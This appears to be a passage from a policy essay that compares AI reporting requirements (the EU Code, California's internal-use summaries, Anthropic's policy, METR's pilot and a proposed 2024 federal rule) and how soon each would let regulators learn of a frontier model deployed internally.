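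The AI Office might know sooner that the model exists, because the Code calls for companies to notify the Commission about a covered model before it goes on the market. But the risk assessment comes with the release. If the office grants the full extension of 15 business days, it will receive an interim report on 1 June and the complete one by 22 June, after 141 days.

The dates for Anthropic's analysis and METR's pilot are the least certain. Anthropic's 30-day deadline starts only when the company determines that the model poses much greater risk, so if it decides in May, it has until June to publish. If it never makes that determination, the policy requires no early analysis. METR's pilot would cover the model only if it was among the company's most capable, and the company could withdraw before anyone else learned that it had taken part.

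If the company never releases the model, neither 1 June report is required. The only report that any law then guarantees is the confidential summary to the states, and only if the company has made an assessment to summarise. OpenAI's research prototype was a model of this kind. The AI Office would learn of such a model only from the Model Report on another model or from an incident report.

The federal rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024 would have handled this case better. Under that rule, a quarterly report on the company's plans for the next six months could have mentioned the model at the end of 2026, a month before anyone used it. The public would not have seen that report either, but officials would have had time to ask questions before February, which none of the arrangements in the table guarantees.

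The legally required report that comes soonest is also among the least detailed. California doesn't specify how long an internal-use summary must be, whereas the EU Code specifies a Model Report's contents in detail. A regulator could combine the two by asking for the contents of a Model Report every quarter for any model in extensive internal use. Companies would object to the cost, with some reason, but they should already have most of the evidence if they tested the model properly before relying on it.
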